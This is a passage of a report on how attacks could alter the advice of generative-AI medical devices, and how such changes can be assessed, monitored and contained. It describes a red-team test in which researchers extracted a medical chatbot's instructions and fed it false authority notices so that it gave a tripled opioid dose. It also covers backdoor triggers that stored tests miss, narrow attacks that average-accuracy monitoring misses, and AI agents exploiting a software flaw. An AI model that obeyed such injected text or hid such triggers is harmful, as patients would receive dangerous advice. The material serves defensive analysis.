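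The share of physicians who deferred to the AI was also 19 percentage points higher when they saw the suggestion and the language model's explanation before making their own diagnosis. A device that displays its advice as soon as the doctor opens the patient's record would follow this less favourable order.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even lower figure from a trial of lung pathology software. Of 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses, 12 (0.2 per cent) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The total includes the many diagnoses for which the software was right. Calculated the same way, the 17 correct answers that physicians abandoned in the CORA study are 2.3 per cent of 736 decisions, rather than 35 per cent of 48. An attack makes wrong answers more common, so the share of wrong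 answers that doctors accept better indicates its effect.

The gap between 0.2 and 2.3 per cent may be partly due to the evidence the doctors had. Those in the pathology trial could examine images of the tissue, whereas the physicians using CORA had only a written question and a few passages. The experiment with altered CT scans showed that an image is a useful check only if it is genuine.

Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. The notes were almost indistinguishable, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the physicians would have rejected bad advice.

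### Patients with nobody to check the answer

Xu and colleagues also tested 623 people with no medical background, who had to decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. A wrong AI prediction cut their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one from a language model. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

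People catch some bad advice unaided. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms. Five of the answers were wrong, and between 11 and 36 per cent of participants, depending on the answer, rated them as accurate. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether participants would seek a second opinion. Participants responded to imagined situations, and the researchers decided which answers were wrong without a clinician's review.

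Doubting altered advice does little to protect patients who don't act on their doubt. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had never discussed AI-generated health information with a professional. The FDA has also warned that a clinician may play no part in a patient's use of a generative mental health device if its maker has not built in oversight.

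Patients can act on bad AI advice even when no one has attacked the system. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites the case of a ChatGPT user who followed its advice on eating less salt and was hospitalised with bromism, or bromide poisoning.

### Which alterations are hardest to catch?

The table ranks the kinds of alteration from hardest to easiest to catch. The order is a judgment based on separate experiments with different participants, because no study here compared the kinds directly.

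| Alteration | What a person must do to catch it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A missing warning or diagnosis | Think of something that isn't on the screen | Studies of AI-written notes; indirect for advice |
| A small change in dose | Recalculate the dose or look it up | Inference only |
| A wrong diagnosis at the top of a list | Rank the possibilities independently | Radiologists followed it 63–80 per cent of the time |
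| Mild false reassurance | Know which symptoms are dangerous | 36 per cent of lay users rated one example as accurate |
| Sweeping false reassurance | Doubt an extreme claim | 11 per cent of lay users rated one example as accurate |

Omissions are the hardest changes to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, makes this point about checking drafts and reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A clinician who was at the consultation knows what the note should contain, but a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar drug may not know that a warning is missing.

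Withholding an AI's answer can also mislead clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their decisions less accurate. Withholding some of the predictions partly restored that accuracy, but it made clinicians miss more patients who needed treatment. The AI predicted diagnoses and did not write advice, but the result suggests that people may take a missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

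Small dose changes rank second, although none of these trials tested them separately. A pharmacist might question a tenfold overdose, but a slightly wrong dose looks normal. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Verifying a dose takes some work when it depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs.

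The evidence on reordered diagnoses is more direct. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. When the advice was a single wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25 to 31 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of the time when the advice included step-by-step reasoning. When the advice was a list of five diagnoses with a wrong one first, they chose that one 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

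Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering anything else. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of those the right one appeared lower down. The published rates don't separate those 3 cases from the 4 in which the right diagnosis was missing. They therefore show how strongly doctors favour the top item, but not what would happen if an attacker only reordered a correct list.

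People seem more likely to accept false reassurance when it is modest. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the most widely accepted wrong answer attributed a headache with disturbed vision to probable eye strain or dehydration. The least widely accepted one dismissed worsening heartburn as never dangerous. The two answers differed in symptoms as well as wording, so the comparison is only suggestive. Mild reassurance may deserve a higher place in the ranking for patients, who often don't know the warning signs a doctor would look for.

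### What the experiments leave untested

Studies of attacks end once the model gives a wrong answer, so the evidence on how people respond to wrong answers comes from separate studies of automation bias. None of the trials described here attacked a working device and followed the altered advice through to a decision about a patient.

The published rates could be higher or lower than those in a real attack. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse might catch an error that a doctor missed, and doctors may take more care with a real patient than with a written case. But an attacker could choose the errors that are hardest to verify and target the patients with the least supervision.

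An attacker could also make errors much rarer than they were in the two trials with planted errors. Half of the recommendations in those trials were wrong, which gave an alert physician several chances to become suspicious. If an attacker altered only one answer in a thousand, the doctor who received it would have seen hundreds of sound ones first.

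## How does altered advice become a risk to safety and effectiveness?

An attacker who alters only one answer in a thousand is hard to catch, but also affects few patients. To judge how much such an attack matters, a manufacturer has to estimate how many people it could injure, how badly, and whether the device would still be effective. Established methods for estimating the risk from faults don't work well for attacks.

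### Why an attack has no failure rate

Manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard that treats risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Suppose an insulin pump's sensor fails once in every 100,000 days of use, and one failure in 50 puts the patient in hospital. If 10,000 patients use the pump, the manufacturer can expect about one hospital admission every 500 days. Engineers can measure the failure rate in a laboratory, compare it with users' complaints and decide whether it is low enough.

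The likelihood of a sensor failure can be estimated from past data because sensors fail at a fairly steady rate. Attackers, however, choose when to act and whom to target, so a weakness can do no harm for years and then injure many patients in a week. FDA concludes in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance on what manufacturers should submit before marketing a device, that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It recommends assessing exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness in the device or the system around it. The agency says manufacturers should do this in a separate security assessment that feeds into the usual safety assessment.

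In its 2016 guidance on devices already on the market, FDA suggests scoring vulnerabilities with a system such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score depends partly on whether an attacker can work over a network or needs physical access, how complex the attack is, what access privileges it requires and whether a user must act first. An attacker needs high-level privileges but little skill to rewrite a device's system instructions. Putting a false kidney result in a referral letter may require no privileges, but it has no effect until a doctor asks the device about that patient.

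Such scores suit conventional flaws, which tend to work every time under the same conditions. A prompt injection may work only sometimes, so its exploitability also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a hidden instruction in a letter has a 1 per cent chance of changing an answer when the device reads it once, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

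The manufacturer then rates how badly an attack could hurt a patient. FDA offers a five-level scale: negligible (temporary discomfort), minor (a temporary injury that needs no professional care), serious (an injury that needs professional care), critical (permanent impairment or a threat to life) and catastrophic (death). The manufacturer uses exploitability and severity to decide whether the risk is controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled (requiring action). If it has no data on probability, it may set the probability to one and assess only the effects of an attack, though FDA prefers a scoring system.

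In FDA's examples, the risk depends heavily on whether an attacker can change what a device does. In one, malware infects a blood analyser but can't manipulate its data, so the risk is controlled. In another, a badly configured database lets an intruder read patients' health information but not edit it. That risk is also controlled, because FDA does not count a loss of privacy as patient harm. In a third, an unauthorised person could reprogram an implanted device such as a defibrillator. The manufacturer knows of no attack and rates the exploitability as moderate, but the risk is uncontrolled because the result could be fatal.

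A risk that is controlled now may not stay controlled. Penetration testers try to break into a product to help improve its security. FDA warns that if they can exploit a weakness, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit over the device's life. Manufacturers should therefore treat known weaknesses as foreseeable causes of failure, even if no attacker has used them yet.

### Losing effectiveness without an identifiable victim

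US law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), FDA considers who will use the device and in what conditions, how reliable it is, and how its probable benefit compares with any probable injury or illness. The section on safety and effectiveness was still in the code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2026). A device counts as effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of its target population.

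An attack makes a device less safe when it leads to a harmful dose or a missed emergency. It makes the device less effective when the device no longer does what it did in testing. The same attack often does both, but a loss of effectiveness can be much harder to notice.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 patients on a blood thinner have a serious bleed each year, and that a device reduced this to 15 in testing by tailoring its advice to each patient. An attacker then makes it give everyone the same standard advice, which any doctor would consider reasonable, and the number of bleeds returns to 20. Five of those patients would have avoided a bleed if the device had worked, but nobody can tell which five, because the other 15 would have had one anyway. An investigator reviewing all 20 cases might find no advice that was clearly wrong.

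An attacker could also make a triage tool send every patient to hospital. The tool would never miss an emergency, but it would no longer sort urgent cases from minor ones. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA has raised the possibility that sending too many patients for further care, as well as too few, is a safety concern. Needless visits can lead to unnecessary tests and delay treatment for other patients. A manufacturer that waited for a report of an injured patient could miss both attacks.

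### A small attack in numbers

An attack that affects a small group of patients can do serious harm while barely changing a device's average performance. In an example with invented numbers, a device makes 10,000 drug recommendations a month for a group of hospitals. An attacker has edited its system instructions so that it often ignores poor kidney function, a condition that can make drugs build up in the body.

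| Step | Invented assumption | Number per month |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | | 10,000 |
| Recommendations for patients with kidney disease | 1% of the total | 100 |
| Altered recommendations | 60% of those | 60 |
| Altered recommendations that clinicians accept | 40% of those | 24 |
| Serious injuries | 10% of those | 2.4 |

The assumption that clinicians accept 40 per cent is plausible, since experiments with wrong advice have produced rates both above and below it.

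If all 60 altered recommendations would otherwise have been correct, the device's accuracy falls by 60 in 10,000, or 0.6 percentage points. The fall is smaller if some would have been wrong anyway. For example, if the device was right 90 per cent of the time before the attack, its overall accuracy falls to about 89.5 per cent, while its accuracy for patients with kidney disease falls from 90 to 36 per cent. The device is no longer useful for those patients, but it could still meet a legal standard based on results in a significant portion of the whole population.

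The figure of 2.4 serious injuries a month is an average. If each of the 24 accepted recommendations independently has a one-in-ten chance of causing a serious injury, about 8 per cent of months will pass without any, even though the device is just as dangerous in those months. Over a year, the attack would cause about 29 serious injuries, but because the patients were already ill, their doctors might blame the disease.

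An attacker could do more damage by targeting more patients. An attack on 10 per cent of recommendations would cause 24 injuries a month, but accuracy would fall by up to 6 points, so somebody would be more likely to notice. The narrow attack does less harm each month but could continue for much longer.

A two-day outage of the same device would probably cause fewer serious injuries than a month of the attack, even though it looks much worse. In a 30-day month, clinicians would go without about 667 recommendations, including about 7 for patients with kidney disease. But they would know the device was down, and they could check doses themselves or ask a pharmacist. The outage would cause as many serious injuries as the attack only if about one in 278 decisions made without the device led to a serious injury that it would have prevented. At a rate of one in 2,000, the outage would cause about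 0.3 serious injuries.

This comparison applies to a single device that clinicians can manage without. An outage across a whole hospital or laboratory service, such as the one caused by the Synnovis attack, can disrupt care for thousands of people. A narrow attack on one device's advice could easily do less harm than that.

### How an attack can make a device more independent

The harm also depends on how much the device can do without a person's approval. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sought comments on how to assess this. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a framework with two axes. One is the device's activity, which ranges from non-directive, to directing somebody's action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to fully autonomous. The other is the consequences of relying on a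 wrong output, which range from limited to severe.

Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, compares the two axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971, because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight. This is compatible with FDA's view that nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack, since Lenz's probability is that of harm once an output is wrong. Trials can help estimate it by measuring how often people act on wrong recommendations.

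The device in the worked example directs action, because it recommends a treatment and a clinician decides. A wrong output can have severe consequences. The next table keeps the 60 altered recommendations and the one-in-ten chance of injury, but changes the share of those recommendations that takes effect. These shares are also invented.

| Activity of the device | Altered recommendations that take effect | Serious injuries per month |
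|---|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | 10%, or 6 | 0.6 |
| Directs a clinician's action | 40%, or 24 | 2.4 |
| Takes action under supervision | 80%, or 48 | 4.8 |
| Acts autonomously | 100%, or 60 | 6.0 |

An attack can move a device from informing action to directing it. A manufacturer might instruct its device to set out a patient's options and mention the relevant risks. An attacker who changes those instructions could make it recommend one option firmly and leave out the risks. Arnold & Porter note that FDA does not see a sharp line between informing and directing. Long conversations already allow a device to drift towards firmer advice. An attacker could speed up that drift, and a few firm sentences at the end might not look out of place.

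An attack can also remove clinicians' supervision without anyone turning it off. Some devices act by themselves in routine cases and refer unusual ones to a clinician. If an attacker stops the model from recognising unusual cases, the device makes no referrals and becomes autonomous in practice. To the clinicians who supervise it, this would look the same as a day without unusual cases.

The device's permissions limit what an attacker can make it do. If the software cannot place orders, the model can only write that it has placed one. An agentic device, which can plan several steps and use other software, gives an attacker more ways to cause harm, and Covington reports that FDA asked whether such devices need extra evaluation and oversight. A manufacturer that rates its device only by its intended behaviour could therefore underestimate the risk. It would be safer to rate the device by the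 most autonomous action it could take if the model followed an attacker's instructions.

FDA's axes are still far from a working rule. Covington notes that the agency has not explained how much evidence it would expect for each combination of activity and consequence, or how the combinations relate to the three existing device risk classes. Arnold & Porter adds that FDA is considering whether a function poses more risk when patients use it than when professionals do, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. The framework could then rate identical software differently depending on who uses it.

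### The test of Doctronic's chatbot

Utah is testing an AI system that renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, and its supervision is due to change in stages. Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs the system. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported that this was the first time an AI system could legally take part in such renewals in the United States. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quoted Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle as saying that physicians oversee every prescription in the pilot's first phase and remain involved after that. If they review a smaller share in later phases, the system will become more autonomous by design, and an attack that a physician would have caught in the first phase might get through.

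In January 2026, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) explains that the researchers first got the chatbot to reveal parts of its system instructions. They then gave it false announcements from a nonexistent medical authority, which it accepted as new medical knowledge. The chatbot listed the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, which Axios describes as three times the typical level for most adults. It also classified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and claimed that authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines.

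Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic on 23 January and two days later received an automated message that the company had resolved it. The researchers replied on 27 January that the flaws remained and they planned to publish. Two days later, Doctronic's support system closed the case again. Mindgard sells security testing and so benefits from publicity about such flaws, but Doctronic did not dispute that its chatbot had produced the answers.

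Doctronic disputed what the test meant for patients. Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system is structured differently. It takes medications from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It works from a list of 190 drugs, can't change a dose, and passes unusual cases to a physician. It also can't renew controlled substances such as OxyContin, and Pavelle doubted that there is a large black market for statins. The altered answers appeared only in the researchers' own session.

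These are strong points if the description is accurate. As in UpDoc, ordinary software outside the model would make the most important decisions, and no conversation could change that software. But Mindgard did not test the Utah system, and its founder, Peter Garraghan, said the firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The claim that the Utah system would resist the same attack therefore depends on the company's own account.

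Some risks remain even with a fixed dose and a list of permitted drugs. If a patient's kidneys have failed since a doctor wrote the prescription, the old dose may now be dangerous to renew. Whether the system would detect this depends on which records it checks and what it asks the patient. Outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews each prescription before authorising it. Axios noted that a malicious user could influence the medical summaries the system produces, and a physician who relied on such a summary might approve an unsuitable prescription.

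The test shows that a medical chatbot already in public use would repeat false information from a user, but not that an attacker could change the advice given to someone else or obtain a prescription. The finding matters most when the person typing is not the patient, or when the false information reaches someone who has to make a decision.

Utah's licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot in April. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the pilot a "flawed regulatory playbook". The state's Department of Commerce had earlier cited Doctronic's data, in which the system's recommendations matched those of human doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases. Critics objected that the finding had not been peer reviewed. Even if the figure were confirmed, regulators could learn little from it about the risk of an attack, because the hypothetical attack on patients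 with kidney disease lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

Suspending the pilot would also take faster renewals away from patients. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told MedCity News that about 125,000 people in the United States die preventably each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. Faster renewals would help only some of them, because many can't afford their medication. But some patients do come to harm when a prescription runs out, and the legal standard weighs benefits against risks.

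### Incidents and demonstrations

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious attack that changed a clinical AI product's advice and harmed a patient. In *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (November 2025), Amanna and Shinde wrote that they knew of no publicly documented large-scale health care data breach that began with an exploit specific to generative AI. They attributed this to how new the systems were in clinical use. Their statement concerns stolen data, and an attacker could alter advice without stealing any.

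Some collections of AI incidents give a different impression because they include laboratory experiments. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), a news article about the Asan Medical Center experiment, in which all the patients were simulated. *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice*, an entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, nevertheless classifies the experiment as an "AI Incident" that led directly to harm to health. An AI system wrote that classification, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. Counting such entries would give a wrong estimate of how often patients are harmed.

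The closest real event involved software that researchers use to build medical AI. In September 2026, Amazon's security team found an unprotected server on which hackers were running Cairn, an open-source tool that directs several AI agents to break into computer systems. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the agents attacked universities in East Asia for about 48 hours. On one target they found MONAI Label, a program for marking up medical images, and discovered a flaw apparently unknown to its developers. They went from mapping the program's functions to writing files on the target's server in about 11 minutes. Amazon linked the operation to China with moderate confidence.

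Developers use marked-up images to train models that read scans. An intruder who can write files on a server that stores these images might be able to change the markings, which would be a form of data poisoning. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the operator asked the agents to obtain shell access, which lets an intruder run commands on a computer. There is no sign that these hackers wanted to change image markings. The agents also failed often, and in one attempt they took 148 actions over 16 hours without getting in.

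*Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaw is now in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. FDA recommends that manufacturers design any weakness in that catalogue out of their devices, since patients are already exposed to it. The case also supports the agency's warning that flaws become easier to exploit over time, because a flaw that no one had reported became usable within minutes once AI agents started looking.

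The table separates attacks that researchers have demonstrated from those that attackers have carried out. It includes the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a US payment company. Amanna and Shinde describe this attack as perhaps the most disruptive security incident in the history of US health care.

| Event | Who did it | What they reached | Altered advice to real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
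| Asan Medical Center experiment | Researchers | General-purpose models | None; the patients were simulated |
| Mindgard's test of Doctronic | Researchers | A public medical chatbot | None; they used their own session |
| MONAI Label intrusion | Hackers with suspected links to China | A university server for marking up medical images | None reported |
| Change Healthcare attack | A ransomware group | Billing and payment systems | None reported |

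The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence of safety. If MedTech Dive is right that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, attackers have had few such devices to target. Hospitals have also had few places to report suspicious advice. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). A clinician who reports a wrong answer may also not know that someone caused it deliberately.

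### Would attackers bother?

Sceptics can argue that criminals have easier ways to make money from health care. The group that attacked Change Healthcare used stolen login details to enter a remote access portal that reportedly lacked a second identity check, then halted billing and payments across the country for weeks. Health care is a favourite target of cyber criminals, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026) reports, from IBM's figures, that the average breach in the industry costs the victim $6.64 million. That cost gives victims a strong reason to negotiate, although it does not measure what the criminals earn.

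In September 2026, the Thai news site posttoday reported that attackers had hit at least ten medical technology companies since the start of the year. The effects ranged from failed computer systems and leaked health data to disrupted treatment.

Changing medical advice is an unreliable way for an attacker to gain anything. In the worked example, the attacker edits the system instructions, but only 24 of the 100 targeted recommendations lead a clinician to act on altered advice. The attacker can't predict which patients will be injured and earns nothing from their injuries. Someone who has broken into a hospital's network and wants to cause chaos could simply shut it down.

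This argument is convincing for criminals who want quick money, and they carry out many of the attacks that hospitals see. It is weaker for people who want to change the advice itself. An abusive partner may want to harm one patient. A drug seller might want a device to favour its product, and would profit from a small shift in prescribing even if it injured no one. A hostile state might want doctors to lose trust in a system used across a country. These motives are plausible, but there is no public evidence that anyone has acted on them against a clinical AI product.

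Even criminals who want money could use altered advice for extortion, much as in the ransom scenario with altered CT scans. This would be slower than encrypting files, and the victim would have to believe the threat. The method might become more attractive as hospitals get better at restoring encrypted systems from backups.

Easier targets also protect devices less than they seem to, because attackers can use them to reach the devices. For example, a stolen password for a billing system may give access to a clinical device's settings too. Attacks are also becoming easier to carry out. The hackers who used Cairn did not need to choose each step themselves, and an attack through a referral letter requires only the ability to write one.

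The sceptics' case is strongest as advice on what to fix first. A hospital with a limited budget should probably secure its remote logins before it worries about hidden instructions in letters, because stolen logins have already caused enormous damage. But a manufacturer can't control its customers' passwords, and a false letter can reach its device without a stolen password. The manufacturer also has to design the product years before anyone knows who will want to attack it. FDA's focus on exploitability suits manufacturers because they can find out how easily somebody could change a dose without guessing whether anyone will try.

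## How can an altered device be detected and contained?

Manufacturers can make a device harder to attack, but they can't rule out an attack. Hospitals and manufacturers also need ways to notice that a device's advice has changed, and a plan for what to do next.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses the change

An uptime check sends the device a request every few minutes and confirms that an answer comes back. Other tools count error messages and measure how long answers take. If an attacker alters the device's advice, the device still passes all these checks because it answers promptly and reports no fault. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, warns that these tools also miss unannounced changes by suppliers.

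*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example from March 2023, when software developers noticed that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. No monitoring system raised an alarm. The change came to light through posts on a developers' forum about a week after it began.

Average accuracy is a better measure than uptime, but a narrow attack barely changes it. In the invented example of the edited system instructions, the device makes 10,000 recommendations a month and the attacker alters 60, all for patients with kidney disease. Overall accuracy falls from 90 to about 89.5 per cent. Clinicians would have to grade roughly 24,000 recommendations, more than two months of the device's output, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

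Experiments outside medicine also show that overall scores can miss changes in a model's behaviour. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), models with a backdoor scored less than 1 per cent lower than the originals on a general benchmark, although the trigger worked more than 94 per cent of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a change that affected only some kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

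### How many outputs do reviewers have to check?

A hospital could ask clinicians to review a random sample of the device's recommendations. If a share *p* of them are altered, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 60 altered outputs in 10,000, *p* is 0.006, and a review of 100 outputs has about a 45 per cent chance of including one. Rearranging the formula gives the sample needed for a chosen chance of success:

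*n* = log(1 − chance) / log(1 − *p*)

A 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one altered output requires a sample (*n*) of about 498 outputs. This assumes that reviewers recognise every altered output they see. If they recognise only 60 per cent, the probability of detection per output reviewed (*p*) falls from 0.006 to 0.0036, and the sample grows to about 831. At five minutes per output, reviewing that sample takes about 69 hours a month.

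Finding no altered outputs in a small sample is weak evidence that a device is unaltered. If reviewers check 100 outputs and find none altered, the true rate could still be almost 3 per cent, or about 295 altered recommendations a month, even if the reviewers would recognise every altered output they saw. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes this kind of limit in the result by stating how large a change could remain hidden when a test detects nothing.

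Reviewers may find altered outputs without realising that the device has been attacked. This device was already wrong 10 per cent of the time, so reviewers who recognise 60 per cent of errors would find about 50 ordinary mistakes and about 3 altered outputs among the 831, with nothing to show that those 3 were deliberate.

Targeted sampling helps with both problems. Of the 100 recommendations for patients with kidney disease, 60 are altered, so reviewers would need to check only 7 to have a 95 per cent chance of recognising an altered one. The pattern would also stand out, because in 20 such reviews they would expect to find about one error before the attack and nearly eight during it.

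The hospital doesn't know which patients the attacker has chosen, but it can list the groups for whom a wrong answer is most dangerous, such as pregnant women, young children and people with liver disease. Reviewing seven outputs from each of 20 such groups would take 140 reviews a month, compared with 831 for random sampling. Both methods need more reviews to detect an attack that alters fewer outputs. If the attacker altered only 10 per cent of the kidney recommendations, reviewers who recognise 60 per cent of altered outputs would need to check 49 from each group, or 980 in total, compared with about 4,992 for random sampling. Reviews limited to the listed groups would miss an attack on any other group, so some reviews should remain random.

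### Repeated tests and hidden triggers

A manufacturer can also store a set of test cases and run them through the device every night. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on a stored set and on fresh cases. It compares the type of outcome that each version chooses, such as answering, declining or referring the case to a person:

*D* = share of cases on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

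Suppose a device referred 40 of 500 stored cases to a clinician last month and now refers only 25 of them, with no other changes. *D* is 15/500, or 3 per cent, and somebody should look at those 15 cases. This check would help detect an attack that stops a device from referring unusual patients. But if the device still answers and only the dose has changed, *D* stays at zero, so *RADE* recommends also scoring whether the answers are correct.

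Stored cases can't reveal a backdoor unless they contain its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a small model that answers questions about capital cities and normally corrects a user who suggests the wrong one. After poisoned training, the model agrees with the wrong suggestion whenever a certain two-word phrase comes first. A tester would have to guess that phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million possible phrases. A manufacturer could run the same 500 cases every night for a year and see only normal answers if none of the cases contained the phrase.

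Testing with fresh cases is slightly more likely to reveal an altered device, because triggers sometimes go off by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, triggers of two or three words went off in at most about 0.3 per cent of ordinary requests. At that rate, 500 fresh cases might produce one or two strange answers, which a tester could easily dismiss as ordinary mistakes.

Engineers can look inside the model instead. As its title indicates, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger in the weights that fine-tuning changed. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reports that, in three language tasks, backdoored models produced abnormal scores when researchers tried large sets of candidate triggers. These methods need access to the model's weights or scores, which a manufacturer that rents a hosted model may not have.

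### Attack, mistake, drift or update?

Reviewers who find an unusual answer still have to explain it. The model may have hallucinated, meaning it produced false information without any interference. The device's behaviour may have drifted because its patients or documents changed, or the supplier may have updated the model.

Supplier updates are particularly confusing because they can change a device's behaviour when nothing in the hospital has changed. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out that a new model version can alter a system's output while the input stays the same, so checking incoming data would not reveal the change. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model running in a product may differ from the one in its compliance documents. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a supplier can also put a different model behind the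 same name, so nothing in an old test result shows that it no longer applies.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, studied this problem at the University of California, San Francisco, where clinicians use AI software to draft their notes. A monitor that watches one chosen feature of the notes detects a change in that feature quickly but may miss others. A monitor that watches many features covers more but reacts more slowly. The team's monitor learns what to watch. It guesses how recent notes differ from earlier ones, scores the next note on that basis and compares the score with the average for a reference set of earlier notes. The evidence, *M*, then accumulates like a gambler's winnings:

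*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁) × (1 + *λr*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the difference between the new note's score and the reference average, and *λ* is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, gains and losses cancel and *M* grows by about one per note, on average. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, a false alarm would therefore take about 1,000 notes or more on average. If every note after a change brought a gain of 10 per cent, *M* would pass 1,000 after 48 notes.

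The team tried this on notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the rheumatology department's software. Monitors that learned what to track detected the update much faster than those that did not. One version also described the change in words, reporting that clinicians were restructuring the drafts and cutting unnecessary text less often. Rheumatologists confirmed that the drafts had improved. Zhou and colleagues caution that such a monitor may pick out something that only accompanies the real cause, so experts still have to interpret the alarm.

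These were large changes. In another of the team's tests, the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent. An attack that altered 0.6 per cent of a device's answers would change such a measure very little, unless the hospital monitored patients with kidney disease separately.

The clues in the next table are inferences from how each cause works, and none is conclusive.

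| Possible cause | Likely pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Scattered errors, some of which change on repetition | Run the same request several times |
| New patients or documents | Answers change along with the inputs | Compare current inputs with earlier ones |
| Supplier update | A change on one date, often across many tasks | Rerun stored cases and ask the supplier for its version history |
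| Attack | Any of these patterns, or errors confined to one group or topic | Compare the instructions, documents and model with approved copies |

Comparing components with approved copies is the most useful check, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the advice.

### Which safeguard closes which route?

No single safeguard covers all the ways into a device.

| Safeguard | Route it closes or narrows | What can still get through |
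|---|---|---|
| Signed models, instructions and data | Replacement or editing after approval | Material that was already poisoned when somebody signed it |
| Document provenance | Guidelines and letters from unknown sources | False content from a trusted source or a stolen account |
| Separation of instructions from data | Commands hidden in messages, records, guidelines or images | False facts and persuasive clinical opinions |
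| Fixed clinical rules outside the model | Doses and drug combinations that break a rule | Wrong facts fed into the rule, and misleading prose |
| Limited permissions | Orders, disclosures and other actions outside the task | Wrong advice within the task |
| Confirmation before action | Harmful actions that a person recognises | Advice that persuades the person |
| Complete logs | None, but they help investigators find the route | Anything, until somebody examines the logs |

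A digital signature is a code that software calculates from a file using a secret key. Changing the file makes the signature invalid, so a device can refuse to load an altered model, adapter or set of instructions. A valid signature proves who approved the file and that it hasn't changed since, but it can't prove that the training data were sound.

A document's provenance is the record of where it came from, who wrote it and who has changed it. A device could use this record to accept guidelines only from approved publishers and kidney results only from the laboratory's own system. This would stop a false result in a referral letter from replacing the real one.

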